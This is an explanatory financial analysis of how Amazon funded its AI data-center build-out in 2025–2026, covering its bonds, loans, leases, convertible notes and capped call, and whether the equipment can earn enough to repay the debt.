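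In 2026, spending cash and losing the interest on it cost Amazon almost a percentage point less than selling three-year notes, but Amazon did not have enough cash to spare. At the end of November, Brill's *Who pays for the AI revolution?* (2026) named Microsoft as the only major hyperscaler that had sold no debt that year. Even Microsoft was looking for outside money by then, according to ServerNews' *Четыре крупнейших гиперскейлера займут ещё $131 млрд на развитие ИИ-инфраструктуры* (2026), which lists it with Amazon, Google and Oracle as planning to raise a combined $131 billion or more from debt and share sales.

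Amazon also borrowed from banks, agreeing a $17.5 billion loan led by Citigroup in June 2026 (Stanciuc, *Amazon takes on $17.5B in new debt*, 2026). Internetua's *Amazon залучила понад $17 млрд кредиту для розвитку ШІ та хмарної інфраструктури* (2026) gives the interest rate as 0.625 to 0.875 percentage points above SOFR, the overnight rate. Amazon could draw the money in stages until the end of September, and had up to three years to repay each part. The three-year notes it sold in July paid 0.40 points above Treasuries. The loan was probably a little more expensive, though the comparison is rough because the benchmarks differ. But Amazon would pay interest only on what it drew, whereas a bond would provide all the money on the first day and charge interest on the full amount from then.

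### Renting from someone else

A company that leases a data center or its chips avoids paying the purchase price up front, but its rent has to cover the owner's costs and profit. It normally has to keep paying even if the chips sit idle. If they are worth less than expected when the lease ends, the owner takes that loss. On 4 December 2026, SpaceX disclosed a lease under which the owner may buy up to about $51.3 billion of AI chips and supporting equipment, according to *Amazon closes a $13 billion convertible, due 2030* (Second Order by TKN, 2026).

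Leasing keeps only some obligations off the balance sheet. US accounting rules require tenants to record most leases longer than a year as a liability, based on the rent they have committed to pay. Renewal periods count only if the tenant is reasonably certain to renew. A company that rents a building for four years at a time may therefore record about four years' rent, even if the building will last for thirty.

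Meta combined a short lease with a separate company. In October 2025, Meta and funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl formed a joint venture to own Hyperion, a data center campus in Louisiana expected to cost about $27 billion. The funds took 80% of the venture and Meta kept 20%. Much of the funds' money came from private credit, meaning loans arranged directly with investors instead of through a public bond sale. Meta agreed to rent the finished campus for an initial four years, with options to extend. The venture's debt does not appear on Meta's balance sheet.

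Few investors would pay for a $27 billion campus if the only tenant could leave after four years without owing anything. Meta therefore guaranteed part of the campus's value for the first 16 years of operations. If Meta leaves and the campus has lost too much value, it must pay the venture, up to a cap.

Suppose a separate company built the $10 billion data center with $2 billion from its owners and $8 billion from lenders, and the tenant left when the building was worth $4 billion. Without a guarantee, the owners would lose their $2 billion and the lenders would lose $4 billion. If the tenant had guaranteed a value of $8 billion, it would have to pay the $4 billion shortfall and the lenders would lose nothing. The more of the value a tenant guarantees, the less risk it passes on, even if the debt stays off its balance sheet.

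Meta's arrangement was also expensive. Press reports at the time put the yield on the private debt at about 6.6%, compared with 5.48% on the 30-year notes Amazon sold the next month. Each extra percentage point on $27 billion costs $270 million a year, which the tenant pays through its rent.

Lenders have since become more demanding. Brill, who manages corporate bonds at the investment firm Invesco, wrote that they increasingly want faster repayment, completed buildings instead of construction sites, stronger leases and more collateral. Invesco may own these companies' bonds, in which case it would benefit from such protections. Amazon's ordinary notes, by contrast, have very few covenants.

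### Selling part of the company

For a company, new shares are the safest way to fund a data center because it never has to repay the money. In November 2026 Anthropic raised $119.5 billion from its stock market debut and a private share sale, according to 金融界's *AI投资热潮掀起史无前例融资潮！亚马逊(AMZN.US)130亿美元可转债发行创纪录 科技巨头加速筹集资金* (2026). If Anthropic's data centers earn less than expected, the new shareholders will share the loss with the old ones.

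Amazon could have raised $15 billion by selling about 57 million new shares, or roughly 0.5% of the company, at its share price of $262.48 on 1 December 2026. The buyers' part of the $76.5 billion profit Amazon made in the year before the November 2025 bond sale would have been about $410 million, well below the $700 million in yearly interest on those notes.

That makes shares look cheaper than they are. If Amazon's profit doubled, the new shareholders' part would rise to about $820 million a year, with no end date. The interest on the notes is fixed and stops when Amazon repays them. Interest also reduces a company's taxable profit, while payments to shareholders do not. A company that expects its data centers to make a lot of money therefore has good reason to borrow and keep the extra profit for its existing owners.

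Oracle had less room to borrow. Its credit rating was already near the bottom of investment grade, and in February 2026 it announced a plan to raise $45 billion to $50 billion that year, about half from bonds and half from shares and similar securities. Oracle said it chose this mix to protect its investment-grade rating. Brill puts the company's bond sales for the year at $25 billion and cites Oracle's widening spreads as an example of lenders reacting to a company's need for money.

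Oracle raised part of the other half by selling mandatory convertible preferred shares. 金融界 reports that Alphabet and Meta also sold such shares in 2026. They typically pay a fixed dividend for a few years and then turn into ordinary shares. Investors treat them more like shares than debt because the company does not have to repay the money. Amazon, with a much higher credit rating than Oracle, did not need to give up as much of its future profit.

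### Did Amazon follow JPMorgan's suggestion?

Before the November 2025 sale, JPMorgan suggested that Amazon could also raise private credit against its data centers, according to TTNews. The bank mentioned a joint venture like Meta's and a sale-leaseback, in which a company sells a building and rents it back.

For example, Amazon might sell a data center to an investor for $5 billion and rent it back for 15 years at $480 million a year. It would get the $5 billion at once and pay $7.2 billion in rent, like repaying a loan at about 5% interest a year. Unlike with a loan, though, the investor would own the building at the end. A sale-leaseback makes most sense if Amazon does not expect to need the building after the lease, or if the investor accepts a low rent because it values the building more than Amazon does.

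A year later, Amazon had largely avoided joint financing with investment firms and leasing chips bought by others, according to 金融界's *亚马逊(AMZN.US)继续为AI支出输血* (2026). This is understandable, since lenders were willing to buy its ordinary notes at spreads of 40 to 125 basis points. Amazon would have had to pay extra to keep debt off its balance sheet, even though it still had room for that debt.

But in October 2026 Amazon disclosed that it had arranged to borrow up to $80 billion against hardware it buys. It may draw the money from early 2027 to the third quarter of 2028. The lenders will get a claim on some of the equipment, though Amazon's filing did not specify which. The loan follows part of JPMorgan's idea because it is tied to assets in the data centers, but it passes little risk to outsiders, since Amazon would still owe the money if the equipment became worthless.

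The facility is more than five times the size of the November 2025 bond sale, and Amazon does not have to use it. If it does, the new lenders will have a claim on the pledged equipment ahead of Amazon's ordinary noteholders.

### How the convertible notes work

On 1 December 2026 Amazon priced $13 billion of convertible notes, the largest sale ever of convertibles that do not have to turn into shares. It had not sold convertible notes since the dot-com era, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Announces $13 Billion Convertible-Bond Sale for Debt, AI Infrastructure* (2026). The notes pay a coupon of 0.75% and fall due on 15 January 2030, and only large institutions could buy them, according to Newsroom America's *Amazon Prices $13 Billion of 0.75% Convertible Senior Notes Due 2030* (2026).

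The sale closed on 4 December. The buyers also had an option to take another $2 billion of notes within 13 days, counting from that date. In its 4 December filing, Amazon reported only the original $13 billion.

The owner of each $1,000 note can take the value of 2.9306 Amazon shares instead of the principal. This sets the conversion price at about $341.23 a share ($1,000 divided by 2.9306), which was 30% above the share price when Amazon set the terms. An owner would do better to wait for the principal unless the shares are trading above the conversion price.

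Amazon will pay the first $1,000 in cash even if the owner converts. It can pay anything above that in cash, shares or a mixture. Unlike Oracle's preferred shares, the notes can't be converted entirely into shares, so Amazon must find up to $13 billion of cash by January 2030.

The extra payment could be large, so Amazon bought protection against it called a capped call. It pays banks and other financial firms about $1.385 billion upfront. If the share price ends above $341.23, these firms pay Amazon the difference on the same number of shares, up to a cap of $524.96, twice the share price on 1 December. Amazon bears any cost above the cap.

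The table gives the result for one $1,000 note if its owner holds it until January 2030.

| Share price | Value of 2.9306 shares | Amazon pays the owner | Capped call pays Amazon | Amazon's net payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $250 | $733 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| $400 | $1,172 | $1,172 | $172 | $1,000 |
| $600 | $1,758 | $1,758 | $538 | $1,220 |

If the share price is $250, the owner gets the principal back and has earned only 0.75% a year. The capped call expires worthless, so Amazon gets nothing for its $1.385 billion.

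At a share price of $400, the owner converts and receives $172 more than the principal. On $13 billion of bonds, Amazon owes $2.2 billion more, and the capped call covers all of it.

At $600 a share, Amazon owes an additional $9.9 billion. The capped call pays its maximum of $7.0 billion, and Amazon pays the other $2.9 billion.

The capped call matters more because it makes the cost of the loan predictable, unless Amazon's shares roughly double, than because it limits dilution, the shrinking of existing shareholders' stakes when a company issues new shares. Companies usually give dilution as the reason for a capped call, but it is a minor concern here. Even with the shares at $600 and no capped call, Amazon could cover the $9.9 billion with about 16 million new shares, or 0.15% of the company.

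### Why 0.75% is not the whole cost

Amazon pays $97.5 million a year in interest on the convertible notes. The same amount of debt would cost $598 million a year at the 4.6% coupon on the ordinary three-year notes it sold in July 2026. The cost of the capped call offsets most of that difference.

A rough calculation spreads the price of the capped call over the life of the notes:

$1.385 billion ÷ $13 billion = 10.7% of principal

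10.7% ÷ 3.1 years = about 3.4% a year

3.4% + 0.75% = about 4.2% a year

This is a simple estimate, not a figure from Amazon, and it is slightly too low because Amazon pays for the capped call at the start. After that payment and the banks' fees, Amazon has about $11.6 billion to spend but owes $13 billion. Treating the difference as interest, with compounding, gives a yearly cost of about 4.6%, almost exactly what the ordinary notes cost in July.

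The convertible could compare more favorably if Amazon's ordinary borrowing costs had risen since then. Jason Wood, who runs an advisory firm specializing in convertibles, told reporters in December that the technology companies' need for money had contributed to a recent rise in interest rates. Each additional 0.1 percentage point of interest on $13 billion of ordinary notes would cost Amazon $13 million a year.

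The capped call also changes when the convertible is cheap. These are the simple yearly costs at the three share prices, excluding fees:

| Share price in January 2030 | Without the capped call | With the capped call |
|---|---|---|
| $250 | 0.75% | 4.2% |
| $400 | 6.3% | 4.2% |
| $600 | 25.1% | 11.2% |

Without the capped call, the convertible would have cost less than an ordinary 4.6% note if the share price ended below about $382. The shares would have to rise about 13% a year to reach that price, and they had risen about 14% in 2026 up to early December. With the capped call, the break-even price is about $530 on the same simple basis, which would require a rise of about 25% a year. By selling ordinary bonds, Amazon gave up the chance to borrow almost for free to avoid the risk of a very expensive loan if its shares rose sharply.

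Much of this cost will be hard to see in Amazon's profits. Companies normally subtract the price of a capped call directly from shareholders' equity instead of recording it as interest. If Amazon does the same, its reported interest expense will be far below the notes' actual cost.

### New buyers or tired lenders?

金融界 describes convertibles as a way for technology companies to reach different investors and lower their interest costs. Reaching different investors is the more convincing motive in Amazon's case. If Amazon had mainly wanted a low cost, it could have skipped the capped call and accepted the risk of paying more if its shares did well.

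The notes do appeal to buyers who would have little interest in an ordinary three-year Amazon bond. A fund that specializes in convertibles gives up about $120 of interest on each $1,000 note in exchange for a possible gain if the shares rise. People with knowledge of the sale said orders exceeded the amount on offer and came from existing and new investors. Amazon declined to comment.

Ordinary lenders also appeared to be growing less eager. Demand for Amazon's dollar notes had looked muted in July, according to *Amazon returns to the bond market for at least $25bn* (Stanciuc, 2026), and buyers had obtained a large concession. Amazon had also signaled that it had met its dollar funding needs for the year. Another ordinary dollar sale in December might have annoyed the funds that bought in July, while a convertible was less likely to compete directly with the notes they owned.

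Wood expects the technology companies to use every market open to them because they need so much money. This makes the two explanations hard to separate. A borrower has the most reason to look for new buyers when its existing lenders want a higher yield for each additional bond, even if they are still willing to lend.

The size of the sale suggests that Amazon was not desperate. Gianpaolo Arpaia, a banker at Citizens who works on convertibles, called the sale very large for the convertible market but not for the investment-grade one. Amazon had raised nearly $100 billion from ordinary bonds earlier in the year and could probably have sold another $13 billion, perhaps at a slightly higher spread. The convertible's holders can demand their principal back after certain events, such as a takeover. Amazon's ordinary noteholders lack this right, but convertibles commonly include it, so it does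 not show that lenders had started to insist on tougher terms.

The $80 billion facility is better evidence that Amazon was preparing for the limits of ordinary borrowing. Amazon arranged the facility before it needed the money, and it offered the lenders collateral, which it had never given its bond buyers.

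## Can the data centers earn enough to repay the debt?

Amazon can almost certainly repay its lenders, because its debts are still small compared with what the whole company earns. The data centers are much less certain to earn more than they cost. Amazon could lose money on every AI chip it bought in 2026 and still repay its bonds from retail, advertising and older computing services.

### Can Amazon pay its lenders?

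Operating income, the profit from running the business before interest and tax, is a better guide here than net income. S&P Global (2026) preferred it for the second quarter of 2026 because gains on Amazon's stake in Anthropic had inflated earnings per share. Operating income was $27.5 billion that quarter, according to *Amazon issues bumper debt offering*, and Amazon reported $28.1 billion for the next quarter. At the average pace of those two quarters, Amazon would earn about $111 billion a year.

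After the convertible sale in December 2026, Amazon owed about $177 billion. At 5%, interest on that debt would be $8.9 billion a year, less than a twelfth of operating income. The actual interest is probably lower, because many of the older notes pay less than 4% and the convertible notes pay 0.75%. The November 2025 notes account for only $0.7 billion of annual interest. If Amazon also drew all of the $17.5 billion bank loan and the $80 billion equipment facility at 5%, interest would rise to about $14 billion a year, or an eighth of operating income.

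A slump in AI would hit AWS hardest. AWS earned $17.8 billion of the third quarter's operating income. The rest of Amazon earned $10.3 billion, which alone is more than four times the company's quarterly interest. Amazon's operating income would fall below its interest bill only if AWS lost 56% of its sales without cutting any costs. That margin will shrink as new data centers open, because each one adds costs whether or not customers use it.

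Amazon must also repay the principal. Its operating cash flow in the year to September 2026 was $168.3 billion, slightly more than all its ordinary long-term debt, and only $8.8 billion of that debt falls due in 2027. In an emergency, Amazon could stop building and pay off its lenders within a few years, but it would still have to pay for leases it had already committed to. At the end of 2025, leases that had not yet begun totaled $96.4 billion, nearly two thirds of it payable after 2030.

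### What the rating agencies think

Moody's, S&P and Fitch kept Amazon's ratings at A1, AA and AA- in the year after the November sale, but Moody's and S&P became more worried about its spending.

On 20 February 2026 Moody's changed its outlook on Amazon from positive to stable, which made an upgrade less likely. *Amazon (AMZN) Navigates Investment Cycle and Strategic Developments* (Rahman, 2026) reports that Moody's considered Amazon's market position dominant but expected that raising capital spending by more than half would weigh on the company's cash and make it rely on outside funding. A Moody's report published three days later, *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* (2026), still listed the old outlook, so even the agency's own publications can be out of date on this point.

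In July Moody's warned that spending plans could "threaten credit quality" at Amazon and five other companies, according to The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending*. In a 30 November forecast reported in 界面新闻's *穆迪：美国六大云服务商明年AI支出或超1万亿美元，融资风险向贷款机构转移* (2026), Moody's did not expect demand for AI computing to weaken in 2027, but it thought shortages of chips and power would make data centers slower and more expensive to build. If cash flow kept trailing investment, companies could end up with more debt relative to their earnings and higher borrowing costs.

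S&P's rating depends on a recovery in cash flow that is still years away. *Ratings & Analysis* (2026) quotes S&P as saying that Amazon and Meta had seen "a more pronounced erosion of financial flexibility" as their AI spending grew, though it expected their cash flow to strengthen. In August, S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) forecast negative free cash flow at all six of the largest hyperscalers in 2026 and 2027, with no recovery until 2029. S&P generally assumes in its models that 2028 will be the turning point, when revenue grows faster and spending grows more slowly.

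S&P also sets a threshold for each company's debt relative to its EBITDA (profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization), above which the company's rating comes under threat. Nangle (2026), in *Are credit rating agencies getting fed up with hyperscalers?*, concluded from one of S&P's charts that Amazon was on track to lose its AA rating by 2027 unless its earnings picked up or it spent less. He added that a committee decides each rating and could find reasons not to cut Amazon's. A Chinese account by 鲍, *标普罕见拉响AI基建信用警报*, overstates the warning by presenting it as S&P's own.

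If Amazon lost its AA rating, it might drop only one step, to AA-, the grade Fitch already gives it. Nangle thought even a high single-A rating would not be much of a disaster for Amazon. He was more struck by S&P's remark that none of the six companies publishes its return on AI investment, so S&P has to assume the investment works out. The AA rating is therefore good evidence that Amazon is strong as a whole, but it adds little to what Amazon says about the data centers.

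Fitch was the least worried about Amazon's debt when the company sold the November notes. *Amazon receives AA- rating from Fitch for proposed notes offering* (2025) puts EBITDA at about $155 billion, growing at close to 10% a year. Fitch's ratio of debt and leases to earnings had been 0.9 in 2024, and Fitch expected it to stay well below 2.0. Amazon owes far more now, but its $164 billion of ordinary debt, excluding leases, is still only about 1.1 times that older EBITDA figure. Fitch gave the July 2026 notes the same AA- rating, with a stable outlook.

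EBITDA makes a company that buys a lot of chips look more profitable than it is. If Amazon spends $10 billion on chips that wear out in five years, the purchase never reduces its EBITDA, even though Amazon must spend the money again to stay in business. A low ratio of debt to EBITDA therefore shows that Amazon could repay its debt if it stopped replacing equipment, but it doesn't show that the equipment was worth buying.

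### What $15 billion of equipment has to earn

Suppose Amazon had spent $15 billion on equipment that lasts five years and is then worthless. To repay the money with interest, the equipment must earn the same amount every year after running costs:

yearly income needed = P × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

Here P is the price of the equipment, r is the yearly interest rate and n is the number of years the equipment lasts. If P is $15 billion, r is 4.68% (the average coupon on the November notes) and n is 5, the yearly payment is $3.43 billion. In the first year, about $0.70 billion of that covers interest and the other $2.73 billion repays principal.

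| Equipment lasts | Income needed if money costs 4.68% ($ billion a year) | Income needed if money costs 10% ($ billion a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 5.48 | 6.03 |
| 4 years | 4.20 | 4.73 |
| 5 years | 3.43 | 3.96 |
| 6 years | 2.93 | 3.44 |

The last column is closer to the return shareholders might want, since they take more risk than lenders. The life of the equipment matters more than the interest rate. Shortening that life from five years to four adds $0.77 billion to the income needed, while more than doubling the interest rate adds $0.52 billion.

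Income also depends on how much of the equipment customers rent and at what price. In this invented case, the equipment would bring in $6.25 billion a year if customers rented all of it at the original price. Power, staff and other running costs stay at $1.5 billion a year.

| Share rented | Rental price | Revenue ($ billion) | Income after running costs ($ billion) | Compared with the $3.43 billion needed |
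|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Original | 5.94 | 4.44 | +1.01 |
| 80% | Original | 5.00 | 3.50 | +0.07 |
| 80% | 20% lower | 4.00 | 2.50 | −0.93 |
| 60% | Original | 3.75 | 2.25 | −1.18 |
| 60% | 20% lower | 3.00 | 1.50 | −1.93 |

With 80% of the equipment rented, a 20% fall in rental prices cuts income by 29%, because the running costs stay the same. Rental prices tend to fall as better chips arrive. If they fell by 15% every year, the equipment would need about $6.6 billion in revenue in its first year to break even, a third more than if prices held steady.

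Long contracts can pass that risk to the customer. According to VectorShift's summary of the July 2026 call, Jassy said that servers break even in under three years, on contracts of five years or more. Chen (2026), in *AWS backlog reaches US$496 billion; Amazon to double power capacity by end-2027*, called Jassy's figures unusually specific. To recover $15 billion in three years, servers must earn $5 billion a year after running costs. If they earned that much for five years, Amazon's return would be about 20% a year.

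If Jassy is right, the equipment will easily earn enough to repay the debt. His figure is hard to check because it depends heavily on which costs he counts. The return would be lower if he also counted interest and the servers' share of the building and the power connection. A five-year contract protects Amazon only if the customer can pay for all five years.

### How long do the chips last?

Amazon assumes its servers and networking equipment last five or six years. In January 2024 it lengthened the assumed life of its servers from five years to six, which added about $3 billion to that year's operating income. A year later it went back to five years for some of its servers and networking equipment, because AI was speeding up technological change. It expected this to lower its 2025 operating income by about $0.7 billion. Neither change affected Amazon's cash.

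Critics think such estimates are still too long. In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry, known for betting against the US housing market before 2008, argued that companies should not be lengthening the estimated lives of their equipment when Nvidia brings out better chips every two or three years. He estimated that large technology companies would understate their depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Nvidia replied that its customers' estimates of four to six years reflected how long they actually used the chips, and that models from 2020 were still in heavy use. Moody's also puts the typical life of a data center's main technology at four to six years.

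The two sides are partly talking about different things. A chip can work perfectly and still not be worth running if a newer one does three times as much with the same electricity. This matters more when power is scarce, because the old chip uses electricity that a better one could use.

The evidence from 2026 favors the longer lives. Jassy said in October that customers were paying more for short-term use of the previous generation of Trainium chips than in the first half of the year, according to 鲍. But customers will rent almost any working chip during a shortage. The harder test will come when supply catches up with demand, which may happen when chips bought in 2026 are only two or three years old.

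If the equipment lasted three years instead of five, depreciation would rise by about $13 billion a year for each $100 billion of equipment. Amazon could absorb that from its operating income and still cover its interest many times over. But the investment would look far worse, because $15 billion of equipment would have to earn $5.48 billion a year instead of $3.43 billion.

Amazon's current profits do not show whether the data centers can repay the debt, because much of the cost has not yet been deducted from them. Its operating margin was 13.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the highest it has ever reported. S&P Global research described by CFO Dive found that the gap between the largest technology companies' capital spending and their depreciation was wider than at the peak of the dot-com boom. Amazon will depreciate today's purchases over the next five or six years, and it will need much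 higher sales just to maintain its margin.

### Forty-year bonds and five-year chips

Amazon's longest note from the November sale, for $2 billion, is due in 2065. If Amazon spent that money on chips that last five years, it would have to replace them seven times before then.

This mismatch does no harm if each set of chips earns back its cost, since Amazon can use the money to buy the next set or repay other debt. But suppose the chips earn only $111 million a year, just enough to pay the coupon. After five years they are worthless, and Amazon still owes $2 billion and another 35 years of interest.

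A 40-year bond also lets Amazon wait for a better time to borrow again. A company that used five-year bonds to buy chips that last five years would have to find new lenders every five years, perhaps during a slump.

Buildings and power equipment narrow the mismatch between the life of the assets and the term of the debt. Foxconn and Epoch AI estimate that computing hardware makes up about two thirds of the cost of a data center. If the hardware lasts five years and the rest lasts thirty, the average life is about 13 years, not far below the 16-year average term of the November notes. If $10 billion of the $15 billion goes on equipment and $5 billion on a building, the income needed also falls, from $3.4 billion a year to about $2.6 billion, although Amazon would have to buy new equipment after five years to keep the building in use.

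A building with a power connection might keep its value even if the chips inside lose theirs, because power is in short supply. Amazon plans to double its 2025 power capacity by the end of 2027, and VectorShift reports that customers have already reserved most of the 2027 capacity. If AI chips improved faster than expected, Amazon could install new ones without waiting for another connection.

Counting on thirty years of demand would be risky, though. Moody's notes that American data center leases used to run for 10 to 15 years, but that AI has led to shorter ones that match the life of the equipment. Tenants want to be able to leave when their chips wear out, which suggests that the hyperscalers are unsure how long they will need the buildings. By owning a data center, Amazon takes on the risk that those tenants avoid.

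### The evidence of demand

AWS's results so far suggest that the spending is paying off. Its sales grew 39.3% in the third quarter of 2026 to $46.0 billion, the fastest growth in almost five years. Its operating income rose to $17.8 billion from $11.4 billion a year earlier, or to about 39% of sales from about 35%.

The increase in AWS's operating income, about $26 billion a year, allows a rough estimate of the return on Amazon's spending. Amazon spent $115.9 billion on property and equipment in the twelve months to September 2025. If that spending produced the whole increase, it earned about 22% a year after depreciation. Measured against the $210.7 billion Amazon spent over the following twelve months, the return is 12%. The true return could be higher or lower, because some of the increase came from older services and some of the money went on warehouses or on data centers that have not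 opened. Both estimates are well above the 4.68% cost of the November notes.

Amazon also has a large backlog of services that customers have agreed to buy and AWS has not yet delivered. Its value grew from $200 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $578 billion a year later, about three years of sales at the current pace. Jassy expected the shortage of capacity to last through 2027, and in July he called the demand Amazon already had for 2028 "striking", according to Millward (2026), in *Amazon Q2 Earnings*. In October he said customers were taking new capacity almost as soon as AWS installed it. He also said more than half of AWS's AI revenue came from inference, or running finished models, which is encouraging because it means customers are using AI as well as developing it.

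Jassy expects AWS to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. That is ambitious for a business of this size, but it requires little acceleration. AWS's sales rose by 8.9% between the second and third quarters of 2026, and four quarters at that rate would amount to annual growth of 41%. Two years of 40% growth would raise AWS's annual sales from $184 billion to about $360 billion. At its present margin, AWS would then earn almost $70 billion a year more. If depreciation and lower prices halved the margin, it would earn about the same as today.

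A backlog is less secure than sales that AWS has already made. Amazon still has to pay to build most of this capacity before AWS can bill for it. The backlog's value also depends on the customers, two of which account for a large share of it.

### How much depends on OpenAI and Anthropic?

Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud services between May 2026 and April 2036, whether or not it uses them (Herrera, 2026, *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit*). OpenAI signed its $38 billion contract in November 2025 and agreed in February 2026 to add $100 billion over eight years. Together these contracts come to $248 billion, or about 43% of the backlog. That share is a rough estimate, because AWS has already delivered some of the services and has not disclosed the size of another agreement it signed with OpenAI in the third quarter.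 The roughly $330 billion from other customers is still more than the entire backlog a year earlier.

Anthropic's minimum payment averages $11 billion a year. That looked manageable in April 2026, when its revenue was running at $30 billion a year, according to The Next Web's *Amazon puts up to $25 billion more into Anthropic*. Almazora (2026) reports in *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* that the company's revenue rose twelvefold in 2025, although it made an operating loss of more than $8 billion. Its total loss that year was $42 billion, but $34 billion of this was an accounting charge, as Dina (2026) explains in *'We must pay Google the difference'*.

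Besides its commitment to Amazon, Anthropic has committed at least $121.3 billion to Google and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. Herrera puts its minimum spending on computing at $389.9 billion, and Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, puts its commitments at $441 billion. The $119.5 billion that Anthropic raised in November 2026 would cover less than a third of even the lower figure, so most of the money will have to come from customers or further fundraising. Anthropic's bills are fixed, but its customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

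OpenAI has also made large commitments to several other suppliers. S&P Global (2025) reported that OpenAI's commitment to Oracle alone was worth $60 billion a year. If OpenAI cannot meet all its commitments, Amazon may receive less than it was promised.

Sean points out that Anthropic's payments fall due only as Amazon delivers the capacity, so Amazon can limit its risk by slowing construction if Anthropic gets into trouble. It could also rent the finished capacity to someone else, which would be easy in a market like that of 2026. But Anthropic would be most likely to fail when demand for AI was falling everywhere, and other customers would then have little use for the chips. According to CRN, Jassy said in 2025 that Project Rainier was built specifically for Anthropic, but that other customers wanted large clusters of Trainium chips.

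Even if Anthropic makes all the guaranteed payments, they may not cover the cost of the data centers. Anthropic says the agreement secures up to five gigawatts of new capacity. At about $33 billion per gigawatt, Amazon's average in 2025, five gigawatts would cost $165 billion to build, well above the guaranteed minimum of $110 billion. Anthropic would presumably pay more than the minimum if it used all five gigawatts, but Amazon has no guarantee that it will.

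### When Amazon funds its own customers

Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and committed up to $15 billion more, according to Herrera. It has also agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, which IFR describes as both a rival and a major customer. Critics call these deals circular because some of the money comes back to Amazon as payment for computing.

Suppose Amazon buys $1 billion of new Anthropic shares and Anthropic spends the money on AWS. Amazon reports $1 billion of sales, but it has only got its own cash back, and it has had to pay for the electricity and chips. In effect, Anthropic has paid for its computing in shares, which may be a good bargain for Amazon if the shares rise.

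If Amazon invested the full $83 billion in the two companies and they spent all of it on AWS, the money would cover about a third of their $248 billion of contracts. Circular funding could therefore account for part of AWS's backlog, but not most of it. It is also hard to tell how much the investments affected the companies' purchases, because both had raised money from many other investors and would probably have bought a lot of computing anyway.

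Amazon's investment in Anthropic has done very well so far. Amazon valued its stake at about $74.2 billion in its April 2026 filing, according to the Miami Herald, which also cited later estimates of $135 billion to $160 billion based on a higher valuation of Anthropic. The highest estimate nearly equals all the ordinary long-term debt Amazon had at the end of September. Anthropic's shares now trade publicly, which should make it easier for Amazon to sell some if it needs cash.

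Lenders should not rely on Amazon's stake in Anthropic to repay the debt. If demand for AI collapsed, Anthropic's shares would lose value at the same time as AWS lost sales, and Amazon, as one of Anthropic's largest shareholders, would push the price down further by selling.

### Why the shares fell in October

Amazon's shares dropped after it published its third-quarter results on 29 October 2026. Herrera reports an initial fall of 5% in after-hours trading, and ABC News' *Amazon's 3Q results miss analysts' estimates, but posts solid sales gains* (2026) reports a fall of more than 6%. Both mention concern about AI spending, but AWS did better than analysts expected. The disappointments were in other parts of the business. Advertising grew by only 12%, and total sales and the operating profit Amazon predicted for the Christmas quarter were both slightly below forecasts.

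Amazon blamed much of the weakness on the timing of its Prime Day sale, which it had held in the second quarter instead of the third in most large countries. It said the change had cut total sales growth by about four percentage points and advertising growth by about 8.5. If so, both should recover quickly. Amazon expected advertising to grow by nearly 20% in the fourth quarter. In early December its shares were still up for the year.

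The fall shows that investors were less willing to overlook a poor quarter in retail and advertising while Amazon was spending so much. It is weak evidence that they expect the data centers to fail. Lenders also have a reason to watch retail and advertising, because those businesses would have to pay the interest if AWS could not.

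## What does borrowing on this scale do to other borrowers and to financial stability?

Heavy borrowing by Amazon and rival hyperscalers has so far mainly raised their own borrowing costs. It has probably pushed up US government yields a little but barely moved average spreads on highly rated corporate bonds. Central banks seem less worried about Amazon's bonds than about weaker companies whose lenders rely on a hyperscaler to keep paying rent.

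### From $88 billion to $600 billion

Amazon was the last of four hyperscalers to make very large bond sales in autumn 2025. Oracle borrowed $18 billion in September, Meta $30 billion in October and Alphabet $25 billion in November, partly in euros. Amazon's $15 billion brought the total to $88 billion. 9fin gave the same figure for hyperscaler sales up to mid-November, so its count seems to include Amazon's sale.

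Bond sales by the hyperscalers Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle rose from $20.1 billion in 2024 to $93.3 billion in 2025, according to figures from the asset manager Vanguard in Chief Investment Officer's *By the Numbers*. The same companies sold another $132 billion in the first seven months of 2026. Alphabet raised $30 billion early that year, partly through a 100-year bond (Gerut, *Amazon's $25 billion 'surprise' bond sale dangled extra yield*, 2026). Its 3-billion-Swiss-franc bond sale was the largest by any company in Switzerland, according to Morningstar's *How Amazon and Alphabet Are Borrowing Billions in Europe for AI* (2026).

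Many other companies were borrowing for AI. By 29 November 2026, AI-related debt sales worldwide had reached $599 billion for the year, compared with $226 billion in all of 2025, according to 金融界's *全球AI相关债务发行今年迄今达5990亿美元 较2025年全年翻倍有余* (2026). June was the busiest month, at $115 billion. Nvidia, SpaceX and Amazon sold about $60 billion of bonds that month.

### Why the totals disagree

| Who counted | 2026 up to | What the count covers | Total ($ billion) |
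|---|---|---|---|
| Vanguard | 31 July | Bonds from five hyperscalers, probably only in dollars | 132 |
| Bank of America | Early July | AI-related bonds, including 194 from hyperscalers | 270 |
| Goldman Sachs | Late July | AI-related debt, about 40% of it from hyperscalers | 489 |
| Federal Reserve | October | Debt for advanced computing, excluding some private deals | More than 680 |
| Market estimate | 29 November | AI-related bonds, loans and private debt | 599 |

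Goldman's July total of $489 billion, reported in 中财网's *AI债务发行爆棚 科技巨头2026年已达4890亿美元* (2026), is almost twice Bank of America's. Hyperscalers account for 40 percent of Goldman's total, or about $196 billion, which is close to Bank of America's $194 billion. The gap comes from other borrowers, for which Goldman counts about $293 billion and Bank of America $76 billion. A count can include chipmakers, data center developers or power companies, and there is no agreed definition of which of their debts are "AI-related".

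Vanguard's figure is probably so low because it compares the hyperscalers' bonds with total US supply, which probably leaves out bonds sold in other currencies. By early July, Amazon had sold $62 billion of bonds in dollars and about $30 billion in other currencies.

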